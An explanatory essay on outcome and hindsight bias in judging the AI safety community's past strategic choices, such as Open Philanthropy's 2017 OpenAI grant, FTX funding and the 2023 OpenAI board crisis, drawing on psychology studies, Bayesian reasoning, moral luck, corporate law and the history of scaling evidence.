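# Outcome Bias in Judging the AI Safety Community's Past Strategic Decisions

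## What outcome bias is and which decisions are at issue

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It has particular reason to watch for outcome bias, because its members made several large strategic choices between 2017 and 2023 and now argue about them knowing the results.

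One of the longest-running arguments is over a 2017 grant in which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics call the grant a serious mistake, and many of them point first to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, which set off a commercial race to build stronger systems. Defenders reply that the sum was small next to what OpenAI later raised elsewhere, and that the board seat gave people worried about safety a say they would otherwise have lacked. The critics may be right, but nobody at Open Philanthropy knew in March 2017 that ChatGPT was coming. Critics who rely on it also need to show that the grant was a poor bet *ex ante*, that is, given what people knew before the outcome.

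### Two biases that look alike

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. A critic shows it by saying now that anyone could see in 2017 where OpenAI was heading, if they would not have said so in 2017. A critic can show outcome bias without misjudging the probability, by accepting that the chance of a bad result looked like one in ten and still rating the grant as a worse decision because the bad result happened.

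Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, demonstrated hindsight bias with a colonial war. Students in Jerusalem read about 150 words on the fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then gave a probability to each of four possible endings. Those who were not told the ending gave a British victory 33.8% on average. Those who read an added sentence reporting a British victory gave it 57.2%, although they were asked to judge by the passage. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38.4%, against 21.3% from students who were told no ending. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, over four events, the average probability of an ending was higher among people who were told it had happened, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

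Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff told a further group to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, the average gain was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed the British had won rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while students who knew no outcome rated it at 4.28. Anyone who rereads a 2017 grant announcement with ChatGPT in mind is open to the same effect, and may see a missed warning in a sentence that once seemed like background.

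Memory is also unreliable. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their forecasts. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. People who now say they had doubts in 2017 may be sincere but wrong, so written objections from the time are much better evidence.

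FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiment and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect in short written cases like Fischhoff's is therefore less settled than the paper's fame suggests.

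### How large outcome bias is

A result can be fair evidence of what the decision-maker knew, so showing that people judge decisions by their results is not enough to show outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) therefore gave their subjects all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. A judge who has that information learns nothing more about the decision from its outcome, so any influence the outcome still has is bias.

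In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They were told to rate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of a case, spaced apart, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect.

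Readers of a medical story may suspect that the physician knew something the text left out, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel decided every chance outcome and that the gambler knew nothing more than they did. In one pair of cases, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble's expected value (the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability) is 0.8 × $300 = $240, so it is a sensible choice for anyone without a strong dislike of risk. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the man 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Across four such pairs, the gap averaged 9.91 points.

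In the same experiment, ratings also depended on outcomes that never happened. A man who took the safe $200 was rated 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. Across the matched pairs this difference averaged 5.03 points, about half the size of the effect of the man's own winnings. People who turn down an opportunity are therefore also exposed to outcome bias whenever others know, or think they know, how it would have turned out.

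In another experiment, the better decision led to the worse result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a fellow student choosing twice between two decks of cards, with the participant and the fellow student each winning $20 for every red card drawn. One deck held 26 red cards and 26 black; the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up. In two versions of the story, the student picks the mystery deck first and the ordinary deck second. If the first card is black, switching is sound, because the draw is some evidence that the mystery deck holds few red cards. If the first card is red, the same reasoning favours staying. So switching after a loss is a better decision than switching after a win. But among readers of the winning version, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among readers of the losing version, 3 became more willing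 and 12 less. About half of each group did not change their view.

People can show outcome bias even when they believe outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight subjects from the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four tended to rate decisions higher when they succeeded. When a judge knows little else, a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision, and Baron and Hershey suspect that people apply this usually helpful rule too widely.

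The famous finding came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Unlike in the original study, each participant saw only one outcome, as people do outside a laboratory. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient chose the operation, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

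| Who made the decision | Effect in 1988 (standard deviations) | Effect in 2023 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Aiyer and colleagues warn that the two columns are not directly comparable, because the 1988 students saw both endings and the 2023 participants saw only one. They also used a single scenario, which may produce an unusually strong effect. No group rated the decision without an ending, so their data can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. The average rating stayed above zero even when the operation failed, so the outcome changed how good the decision looked but did not make participants as a group judge it wrong.

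Almost all the students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. Only 44 of the 2023 participants said so, and on average the participants leaned firmly towards counting outcomes. Most of them therefore did not violate their own standard by showing the bias. The 44 who said outcomes should not count also showed it, at 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08).

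Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale), and thought it more likely that most people would have made the same choice (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The belief that most people would have made the same choice accounted for about 15% of the bias, in an analysis that Aiyer and colleagues had not preregistered. None of the other explanations they tested accounted for any of it.

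### Evidence from sport

Unlike people answering questionnaires, professional coaches have money and jobs at stake, and close basketball games make it unusually easy to separate luck from skill. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared what National Basketball Association (NBA) coaches did after very narrow wins and very narrow losses. A team that wins by one point and a team that loses by one point have played about equally well. Price, describing the work in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, reports that the two kinds of team had nearly identical winning records over the five games before and the five games after. The result of such a close game is therefore almost no evidence of whether the coach's strategy was sound, and a coach who learned only from evidence would react to both results in the same way.

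Coaches did not. Price writes that, over more than 20,000 games, they were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, from the economists' own university, BYU, gives rates of about a third after narrow losses and a quarter after narrow wins, which would be a larger gap in the same direction.

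The economists also isolated luck by looking at the opposing team's free throws, which a coach can do almost nothing to influence. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. The effect is small, but it shows coaches responding to chance. Betting markets support treating these free throws as luck, since the point spread set before a game had almost no correlation with which team was luckier at the free-throw line.

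Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump in the NBA, the top women's professional league, college basketball and American football, although in some cases it had weakened over time. European football is a closer parallel to the AI safety debate because the people judging the choices did not make them. Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, studied managers replaced mid-season by clubs in the five main leagues, and concluded that clubs reacted more to recent results than to measures of underlying performance.

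This research does not apply neatly to AI strategy. A coach makes the same kind of choice dozens of times a year, and an economist can compare hundreds of near-identical games. The 2017 grant happened only once, and its results had no known odds. People judging the AI cases therefore know far less about the probabilities than Baron and Hershey's subjects did, so the outcomes may give them some real information. Hindsight bias can also more easily distort their estimates of what was likely, and so make their verdicts harsher or kinder.

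### The five decisions

Six organisations and movements recur in the arguments. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. Many of its members came to see AI as a leading threat to humanity's future. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has close ties to that movement, and most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit that long worked on the mathematical theory of making powerful AI safe. The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name.

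OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company to both build advanced AI and study its safety. The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

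| Date | Decision | Who decided | Stated aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | A part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, with a board seat | OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019; Karnofsky left the board in 2021; ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| November 2018 | Policy of leaving most new research results unpublished ("nondisclosed by default") | MIRI's leadership | Freedom to pursue new ideas without helping others build more capable AI | MIRI said in late 2020 that the research had largely failed; it later turned mainly to policy and public communication |
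| 2021 | Founding and early funding of Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff, and investors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Safety research on advanced models, and AI systems that people can interpret and steer | Anthropic released its Claude models from 2023 and became one of OpenAI's main competitors |
| 2022 | Acceptance of FTX money | Grantees across the community, and the staff who ran the Future Fund | More work on AI safety and other long-term risks | FTX went bankrupt in November 2022; the fund's staff resigned; a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 |
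| November 2023 | Removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive | Four of the board's six directors | Effective oversight, after what the board called a lack of consistent candour | Most employees threatened to leave; Altman returned within a week; three of the four directors left the board |

The last column lists what happened after each decision, which may differ a good deal from what the decision caused. OpenAI might have released ChatGPT on the same day even without Open Philanthropy's money.

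### What a reviewer has to answer

Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing decisions that turned out badly from the position of the decision-maker at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing people's attention to a decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating reduced outcome bias. A review of any of the five decisions should therefore consider the outcome last.

1. What did the decision-makers know, and what could they have learned at reasonable cost? For the OpenAI grant this includes the laboratory's public statements up to March 2017 and whatever its leaders would have told a prospective funder who asked.
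2. What were the options? The fair comparison is with things the decision-makers could actually have done, such as a smaller grant, stricter conditions, or the same money spent elsewhere.
3. Who objected, and why? A dated objection that named the mechanism by which things later went wrong is much stronger evidence than general unease, or than doubts that someone recalls years afterwards.
4. How likely did the bad result look? Even a rough range helps, provided the reviewer builds it from the first three answers and from how often similar ventures had failed in similar ways.
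5. What does the outcome add? It may reveal something about what the decision-makers privately knew, or about how well they reasoned, and the reviewer has to say which before letting it change the verdict.

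## How far an outcome should change the verdict on a decision

Someone reviewing the 2017 grant today can read the announcement and what the people involved have said since, but has little access to the phone calls, the early drafts and the doubts that staff kept to themselves. If the grant turned out badly, that is some reason to suspect a fault in what the reviewer can't see. Outcomes should therefore affect the verdict, but it is hard to work out how much.

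### Why a failure is evidence at all

Baron and Hershey divide the information about a decision by who holds it. *Actor Information* belongs only to the decision-maker, *Judge Information* only to the person who evaluates the decision later, and *Joint Information* to both. The outcome is Judge Information because it came after the choice, so knowing it could not have improved the decision. But it may be a clue to the Actor Information. A judge who does not know what odds a surgeon had in mind can reasonably guess that death seemed more likely to the surgeon if the patient died than if he lived.

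Baron and Hershey expect results to be most useful for judging a decision when the decision-maker knows far more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Reviewers therefore have less reason to judge an organisation's decision by its result if the organisation published its reasoning before the result came in.

People can also learn from an outcome how to make the next decision without changing their verdict on the last one. Someone drawing cards from a deck whose contents are unknown learns a little about the deck from each card. Similarly, a funder who has backed nine young laboratories may know better how to treat the tenth, even if all nine grants were sensible at the time.

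Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the problem in *Judgment by outcomes*, asking when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. In a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) described them as challenging the validity of the research on the grounds that the studies had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. He objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". He also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

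Even if careless decisions usually end badly, a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that a decision was probably careless. Inferring carelessness this way is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that since rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it rained. A burst pipe could also have wet the street. The inference about carelessness doesn't follow if careful decisions also end badly quite often, or if careless decision-makers are rare. Anyone who wants to infer a fault from a failure needs figures for how often careful decisions end badly and how common careless decision-makers are.

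### Working out the size of the change

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a failed decision it reads:

P(careful | failure) = P(failure | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(failure)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer starts out 70% confident that a decision-maker was careful, and thinks that careful bets of this kind fail 40% of the time and careless ones 60%. Out of 1,000 such decision-makers, 700 would be careful, and 280 of those would fail. The other 300 would be careless, and 180 of those would fail. Careful people would account for 280 of the 460 failures, or 61%. A failure should therefore lower the reviewer's confidence from 70% to 61%, so the decision-maker was still probably careful.

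Now suppose that careful bets fail 10% of the time and careless ones fail 95% of the time. Then 70 of the 700 careful people and 285 of the 300 careless people fail. The chance that a person who failed was careful is 70 ÷ 355, or about 20%.

The starting confidence was the same both times, but the likelihood ratio differed. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. It is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in one case and 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5 in the other. A reviewer who prefers odds can multiply the starting odds that the person was careless, 3 to 7, by each ratio. This gives 4.5 to 7 and 28.5 to 7, which are equivalent to a 61% and a 20% chance that the person was not careless.

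| Careful bets that fail | Careless bets that fail | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Chance the person was careful, after a failure | Chance the person was careful, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 61% | 78% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 20% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 70% | 70% |

The formula does not include the severity of the failure. If careless funders end up in a scandal twice as often as careful ones, the ratio is 2, whether the scandal costs a thousand dollars or a billion. Severity matters only when it helps to tell careless people from careful ones, which it sometimes does. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish worse harms more severely, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the scale of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were.

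The last row of the table describes Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles. However carefully a man has thought, he will lose one time in five when his chance of winning is 80%. The ratio is therefore 1, and a loss should not change the verdict on his decision, but participants rated him lower when he lost.

Judging a decision by its outcome is slightly easier to excuse in medical cases, since a death might reflect badly on the physician's skill. Baron and Hershey removed that excuse in a later experiment. They told participants that the staff of a large hospital carried out every procedure, that the physician had no control over which staff member did it, and that there was no further relevant information to discover. They then asked participants to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Even excluding participants who thought outcomes ought to count towards competence,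 the average prediction was 3.41 points higher when the case had ended well. Some people who defended counting outcomes seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey concede that participants may not have believed what they were told about the physician's knowledge, but the judgment would still be biased if they had no good reason for disbelieving it.

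Nobody has data on how often careful and careless people fail at founding AI companies, so reviewers of the five AI decisions have to estimate both rates. Starting from ordinary cases is safest. New research often fails no matter who plans it, so a failed research programme is weak evidence against the people who chose it. A missed payroll at an organisation with money in the bank is strong evidence against its managers, because careful managers almost never let that happen.

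A reviewer can also count the same fault twice. Suppose the internal memo on a grant becomes public and has no budget for the risk that later materialised. The reviewer rightly marks the grant down for that. Marking it down again on the ground that failures suggest hidden faults would penalise the grant a second time for the fault already found in the memo. As more of the record comes out, Actor Information becomes Joint Information and the likelihood ratio of the bare outcome moves towards 1.

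### The case against learning from dramatic events

Community members often treat a large failure as a reason to rethink everything at once. Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (January 2024) makes the best-developed argument against doing that. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, belongs to the effective altruism movement and admits he is being defensive about it.

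Alexander starts with the question of whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and argues that the answer hardly matters for policy. In his example, someone before the pandemic gives equal weight to two theories, one putting the chance of a pandemic caused by a lab leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Their overall estimate is about 21%. If they learn that COVID was a lab leak, Bayes' rule shifts the weights to about 76–24 and raises their estimate for the next decade to 27.5%. If they learn that it wasn't, the estimate falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% as well.

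He recommends settling the probabilities, and the precautions they justify, before anything happens. A government that expected an enormous terrorist attack about once in fifty years should have spent accordingly before September 2001 and kept spending the same amount afterwards.

Alexander thinks the two biggest disasters in effective altruism were the collapse of FTX in November 2022 and the failed removal of Sam Altman a year later. He points out that people loudly drew opposite lessons from the two.

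| Lesson people drew from FTX | Lesson people drew from the OpenAI board |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without conclusive proof | Don't accuse a chief executive without conclusive proof |
| A company needs a strong board | An overly strong board is dangerous |
| In a scandal, say nothing until a good lawyer approves | Get your side of the story out immediately |
| Do the right thing and stop playing clever strategic games | Play corporate politics well or lose at once |

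Alexander does not deny that the movement made mistakes both times. He argues that the right number of warning signs to wait for is somewhere in between, and that people find it by looking at many cases. Someone who reacts as strongly as possible to one failure will overshoot and make the opposite mistake.

He is writing mainly about what to expect next, but the pairs also help check verdicts about the past. A reviewer who blames people for failing to confront Sam Bankman-Fried on suspicion has to give the OpenAI directors some credit for confronting Altman, whose candour they doubted. A reviewer who condemns both groups needs a standard that both could have met, stated without mentioning how either case turned out.

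### What the argument leaves out

Alexander works through the arithmetic for a lab leak but not for FTX, where the same formula can produce a much larger change. His estimate changes little because the event already had a substantial chance under both theories. Suppose someone in 2021 was 90% sure that the chance of a giant fraud by one of the movement's main donors was 1% per decade, and allowed a 10% chance that it was 30%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. After one such fraud, the probability of the 30% theory rises from 10% to 77%, and the estimate for the next decade rises to about 23%, six times what it was.

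He accepts this in principle. His list of exceptions includes events that people thought nearly impossible. For example, he says that anyone who learns that King Charles is secretly a lizardman should revise their opinion of Joe Biden. So the disagreement is about how likely people thought such a fraud was beforehand. People who had expected something of the kind have little to revise, but those who had never considered it have a lot, and it would be odd for them to react as calmly.

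A large change of mind after an event shows that the earlier estimate of its probability was low, but it doesn't show that whoever made the estimate was careless. To call the estimate a fault, a reviewer also needs to show that a careful person with the information available at the time would have given the event a substantial probability.

Alexander also makes an exception for events that expose a flaw in the model itself. Suppose a hospital records two medication errors a month. A patient dies, and the inquiry finds that night staff had no way of recording errors. The hospital must now add one error to its count and also doubt every monthly figure it ever relied on. Bankruptcies and lawsuits often have a similar effect because they force the release of financial records and emails. What these reveal may matter far more to a verdict than the collapse that led to their release.

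The two columns of lessons may reflect a single weakness, which is that people in the movement were poor judges of how powerful executives and institutions behave, and so trusted one chief executive too much and misjudged the strength of another. Both failures would then be evidence about the same hypothesis, so their likelihood ratios would multiply. If each failure had a ratio of only 1.5, the combined ratio would be 2.25, which would lower the reviewer's original 70% confidence to 51%. Alexander makes a similar point when he says that one mass shooting by somebody who shared all his views would not change his beliefs, but two in a row would. How far this applies here depends on whether the same people, or the same habits of thought, lay behind both failures. If they did not, the combined ratio counts against the movement in general but not against any particular person.

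Alexander's fullest concession is that dramatic events can help people act together, whatever their value as evidence. He writes that most insiders already knew about abuse in Hollywood, but the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein gave everyone who wanted to act a moment when others would join them. A disaster can likewise rally support for a reform that was already overdue. It is therefore a good occasion for a review, provided the reviewers don't conclude from the disaster alone that the original decision was wrong.

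### How philosophers and courts treat the same problem

Philosophers call the general problem moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, it occurs when people can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what they judge depends on factors beyond that person's control. This conflicts with the Control Principle, the widely shared intuition that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern debate in the 1970s.

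Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, distinguished several kinds of luck. The relevant kind here is *resultant luck*, or luck in how things turn out. In the standard example, two otherwise conscientious drivers have forgotten to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Williams's example is a lightly fictionalised version of the painter Gauguin, who has to choose a life of painting without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thought people would judge the choice differently depending on how the painting went. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* considers Williams's argument less successful than Nagel's, though both cast doubt on the idea that luck can't affect a person's moral standing.

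The debate is still open, but a reviewer doesn't need to settle it to judge a decision. Both drivers neglected their brakes before any child appeared, so their decisions were equally bad, even though nobody thinks to investigate the one who got home safely. Reasonable people disagree about whether the unlucky driver is also more to blame, or owes more to the family, but that is a separate question. Much of the anger in arguments about the AI cases seems to concern what people owe after a bad result. Someone can owe an apology, a repayment or a change of course without having made a worse decision than a luckier colleague.

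Company law is closer to a settled answer. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges do not second-guess directors who used a rational process and considered all the important information reasonably available to them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup shareholders sued the company's directors on its behalf, claiming that the board had missed obvious red flags. Open Casebook's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* treats the suit as typical of those that followed the crisis. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed nearly all of it in February 2009. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) reports that he saw shareholders trying to hold directors liable for decisions that, "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company". He allowed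 one claim to proceed, which challenged the board's approval of a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive, Charles Prince.

The court had two reasons, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A court looking back can hardly ever determine whether directors evaluated a risk properly, and directors who feared liability for every "wrong" decision would stop taking the risks that earn investors their returns. The protection has limits. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* explains that where a company's charter shields its directors as Delaware law permits, shareholders who allege failed oversight must show bad faith. Two weeks before the Citigroup ruling, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Delaware Chancery Court Refuses To Hold Citigroup's Directors Personally Liable*, another judge of the same court refused to dismiss claims against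 executives of the insurer AIG. Those claims concerned alleged fraud rather than ordinary business risk.

The court's test of process and reasonably available information applies well to AI strategy, but its leniency applies less well. Judges have good reason to set a very high bar for making directors pay out of their own pockets. Someone reviewing a past grant usually wants to know whom to trust with the next one, so an honest but sloppy decision matters a good deal. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies, so they can tolerate directors who gamble sensibly and sometimes lose. The public can't spread its exposure to advanced AI in the same way, so a critic could fairly hold the people who take risks with it to a stricter standard than Citigroup's board. That standard would still apply to what people did at the time, so a defender can accept it without conceding anything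 about the result.

### Sorting later evidence

Evidence about an old decision keeps arriving for years, through court exhibits, leaked emails, memoirs and results. For each item, a reviewer should ask whether it was already true when the decision was made and, if so, whether the decision-maker knew it or could have learned it with reasonable effort.

| What came to light later | Example | How to count it |
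|---|---|---|
| A fact that existed, and that the decision-maker knew or could have learned at reasonable cost | Plans that OpenAI's leaders would have described to a funder who asked in March 2017 | In full, for or against the decision |
| A fact that existed, but that the decision-maker could not have learned at reasonable cost | Accounts that a company successfully hid from its own professional investors | Not against the decision, though it shows where to look next time |
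| An event that came afterwards | The release of ChatGPT in 2022 | Only as a clue to what the reviewer still can't see, weighted by its likelihood ratio |

Many later events reveal a fact that already existed when the decision was made, and the reviewer should look for it. OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board had removed Altman, so the threat by itself can't count against the directors. But the loyalty behind it already existed. If the directors could have gauged that loyalty without revealing their plan, their failure to do so should count against them, even if the staff had stayed quiet.

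Later recollections, such as a memoir published in 2024, may be new evidence about an old fact, but they count for little unless an email or diary from the time supports them.

Facts about the technology itself are the hardest to sort. If larger models trained on more data were going to keep improving, that was as true in March 2017 as when ChatGPT came out. It counts against a funder only to the extent that somebody could have found it out by March 2017.

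## What could be known about scaling and AI companies between 2015 and 2021

What someone could have known in March 2017 depends mostly on when each document was written and when outsiders could first read it. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led its research, told two colleagues by email that human-level AI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) released the email seven years later, in a collection meant to show that Elon Musk had once wanted a for-profit company. Open Philanthropy could not have considered it when making its grant, because Sutskever wrote it four months afterward.

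### Sorting documents into three columns

A reviewer can enter each fact in a table with three columns. The first lists what anyone could read at the time, such as announcements, research papers and interviews. The second lists what insiders knew from emails, private notes and unpublished results, and the third lists when and how that insider knowledge became public. The reviewer then marks the date of the decision to show which entries came too late to inform it.

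The last column matters because lawyers and press offices choose to release the documents that help their side. It also helps with facts that are hard to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that in September 2017 Musk's wealth manager registered a company that was to house OpenAI's work. Company registrations are public, but nobody outside the negotiations had a reason to look for this one, so for a reviewer's purposes it was insider knowledge until OpenAI pointed to it in December 2024.

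### The record on scaling

Scaling means improving AI systems by training larger models on more data with more computing power. This approach now looks obvious, so hindsight bias is a particular risk when judging what people could have known about it between 2015 and 2021.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 and found one survey without serious problems in how it chose its participants. It had asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. He gave very little weight to trends in computing power, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

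In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within 20 years. He thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) might be enough. He credited better hardware with much of deep learning's success but did not predict that spending on computing would drive later progress.

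A careful funder in early 2017 could therefore believe that very powerful AI might arrive within a couple of decades. Many people thought even that was far-fetched. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, has since admitted that he dismissed the danger because it seemed weird.

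The narrower belief that scaling itself would bring most of the progress had little support even inside OpenAI. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters mattered less.

Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. In an update of 12 June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips. OpenAI had learned this partly from training agents to play the video game Dota 2.

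On the same day, eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design later used in ChatGPT. They tested it mainly on translation and trained their best version in three and a half days on eight chips. The design let many chips share the work, which later made very large models practical. At the time, the paper justified expecting better and cheaper translation, and perhaps progress on other language tasks. In his update, Sutskever named a different technique as a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for human-level AI. This was self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing against each other. His $10 billion estimate a month later came with a forecast that also relied on self-play.

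Outsiders learned about the importance of computing power in May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*. They found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a more than tenfold increase each year. This justified believing that laboratories would keep paying for bigger runs, at least for a while. It was weaker evidence that the results would keep improving, because the analysis did not measure how well the models performed.

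Better evidence about results came in February 2019 with GPT-2. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word on millions of web pages, yet it could write plausible stories and, rather badly, translate and summarise. OpenAI withheld the full version until that November for fear of misuse, which some researchers dismissed as publicity. A reader in 2019 could reasonably conclude that larger models had more general skill, though nobody could tell from two models how long that trend would last. Altman had expected something similar, telling Musk in December 2018 that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year.

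In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as models grew. If L is the loss and N the number of parameters, then, with enough data and training,

L ∝ N^−0.076

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. A company could now use cheap small models to estimate how well an expensive large one would predict text. No one could tell from the formula which skills would come with a lower loss, or whether the curve would eventually flatten.

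GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, tested scaling at 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer on the model, while many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that it would work. Hao wrote that account years later, but it suggests that the decision to build GPT-3 was a contested bet.

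By the end of 2020, the scaling curve for language models and a dramatic example of it, GPT-3, were both public. Anyone who backed an AI company in 2021, including Anthropic's early supporters, could have read about them, but Open Philanthropy could not have when it funded OpenAI in 2017.

### What OpenAI's founders discussed in private

At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI announced that it had $1 billion in commitments and no obligation to earn a financial return. Karnofsky repeated the $1 billion figure in May 2016. In November 2015, Musk had urged his co-founder Greg Brockman to announce that sum instead of $100 million so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not give. In its first release of emails, OpenAI reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other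 donors.

The founders had also considered a business from the start. In emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed in May 2015 that a non-profit hold the technology while its staff earned "startup-like compensation". That November, Musk suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

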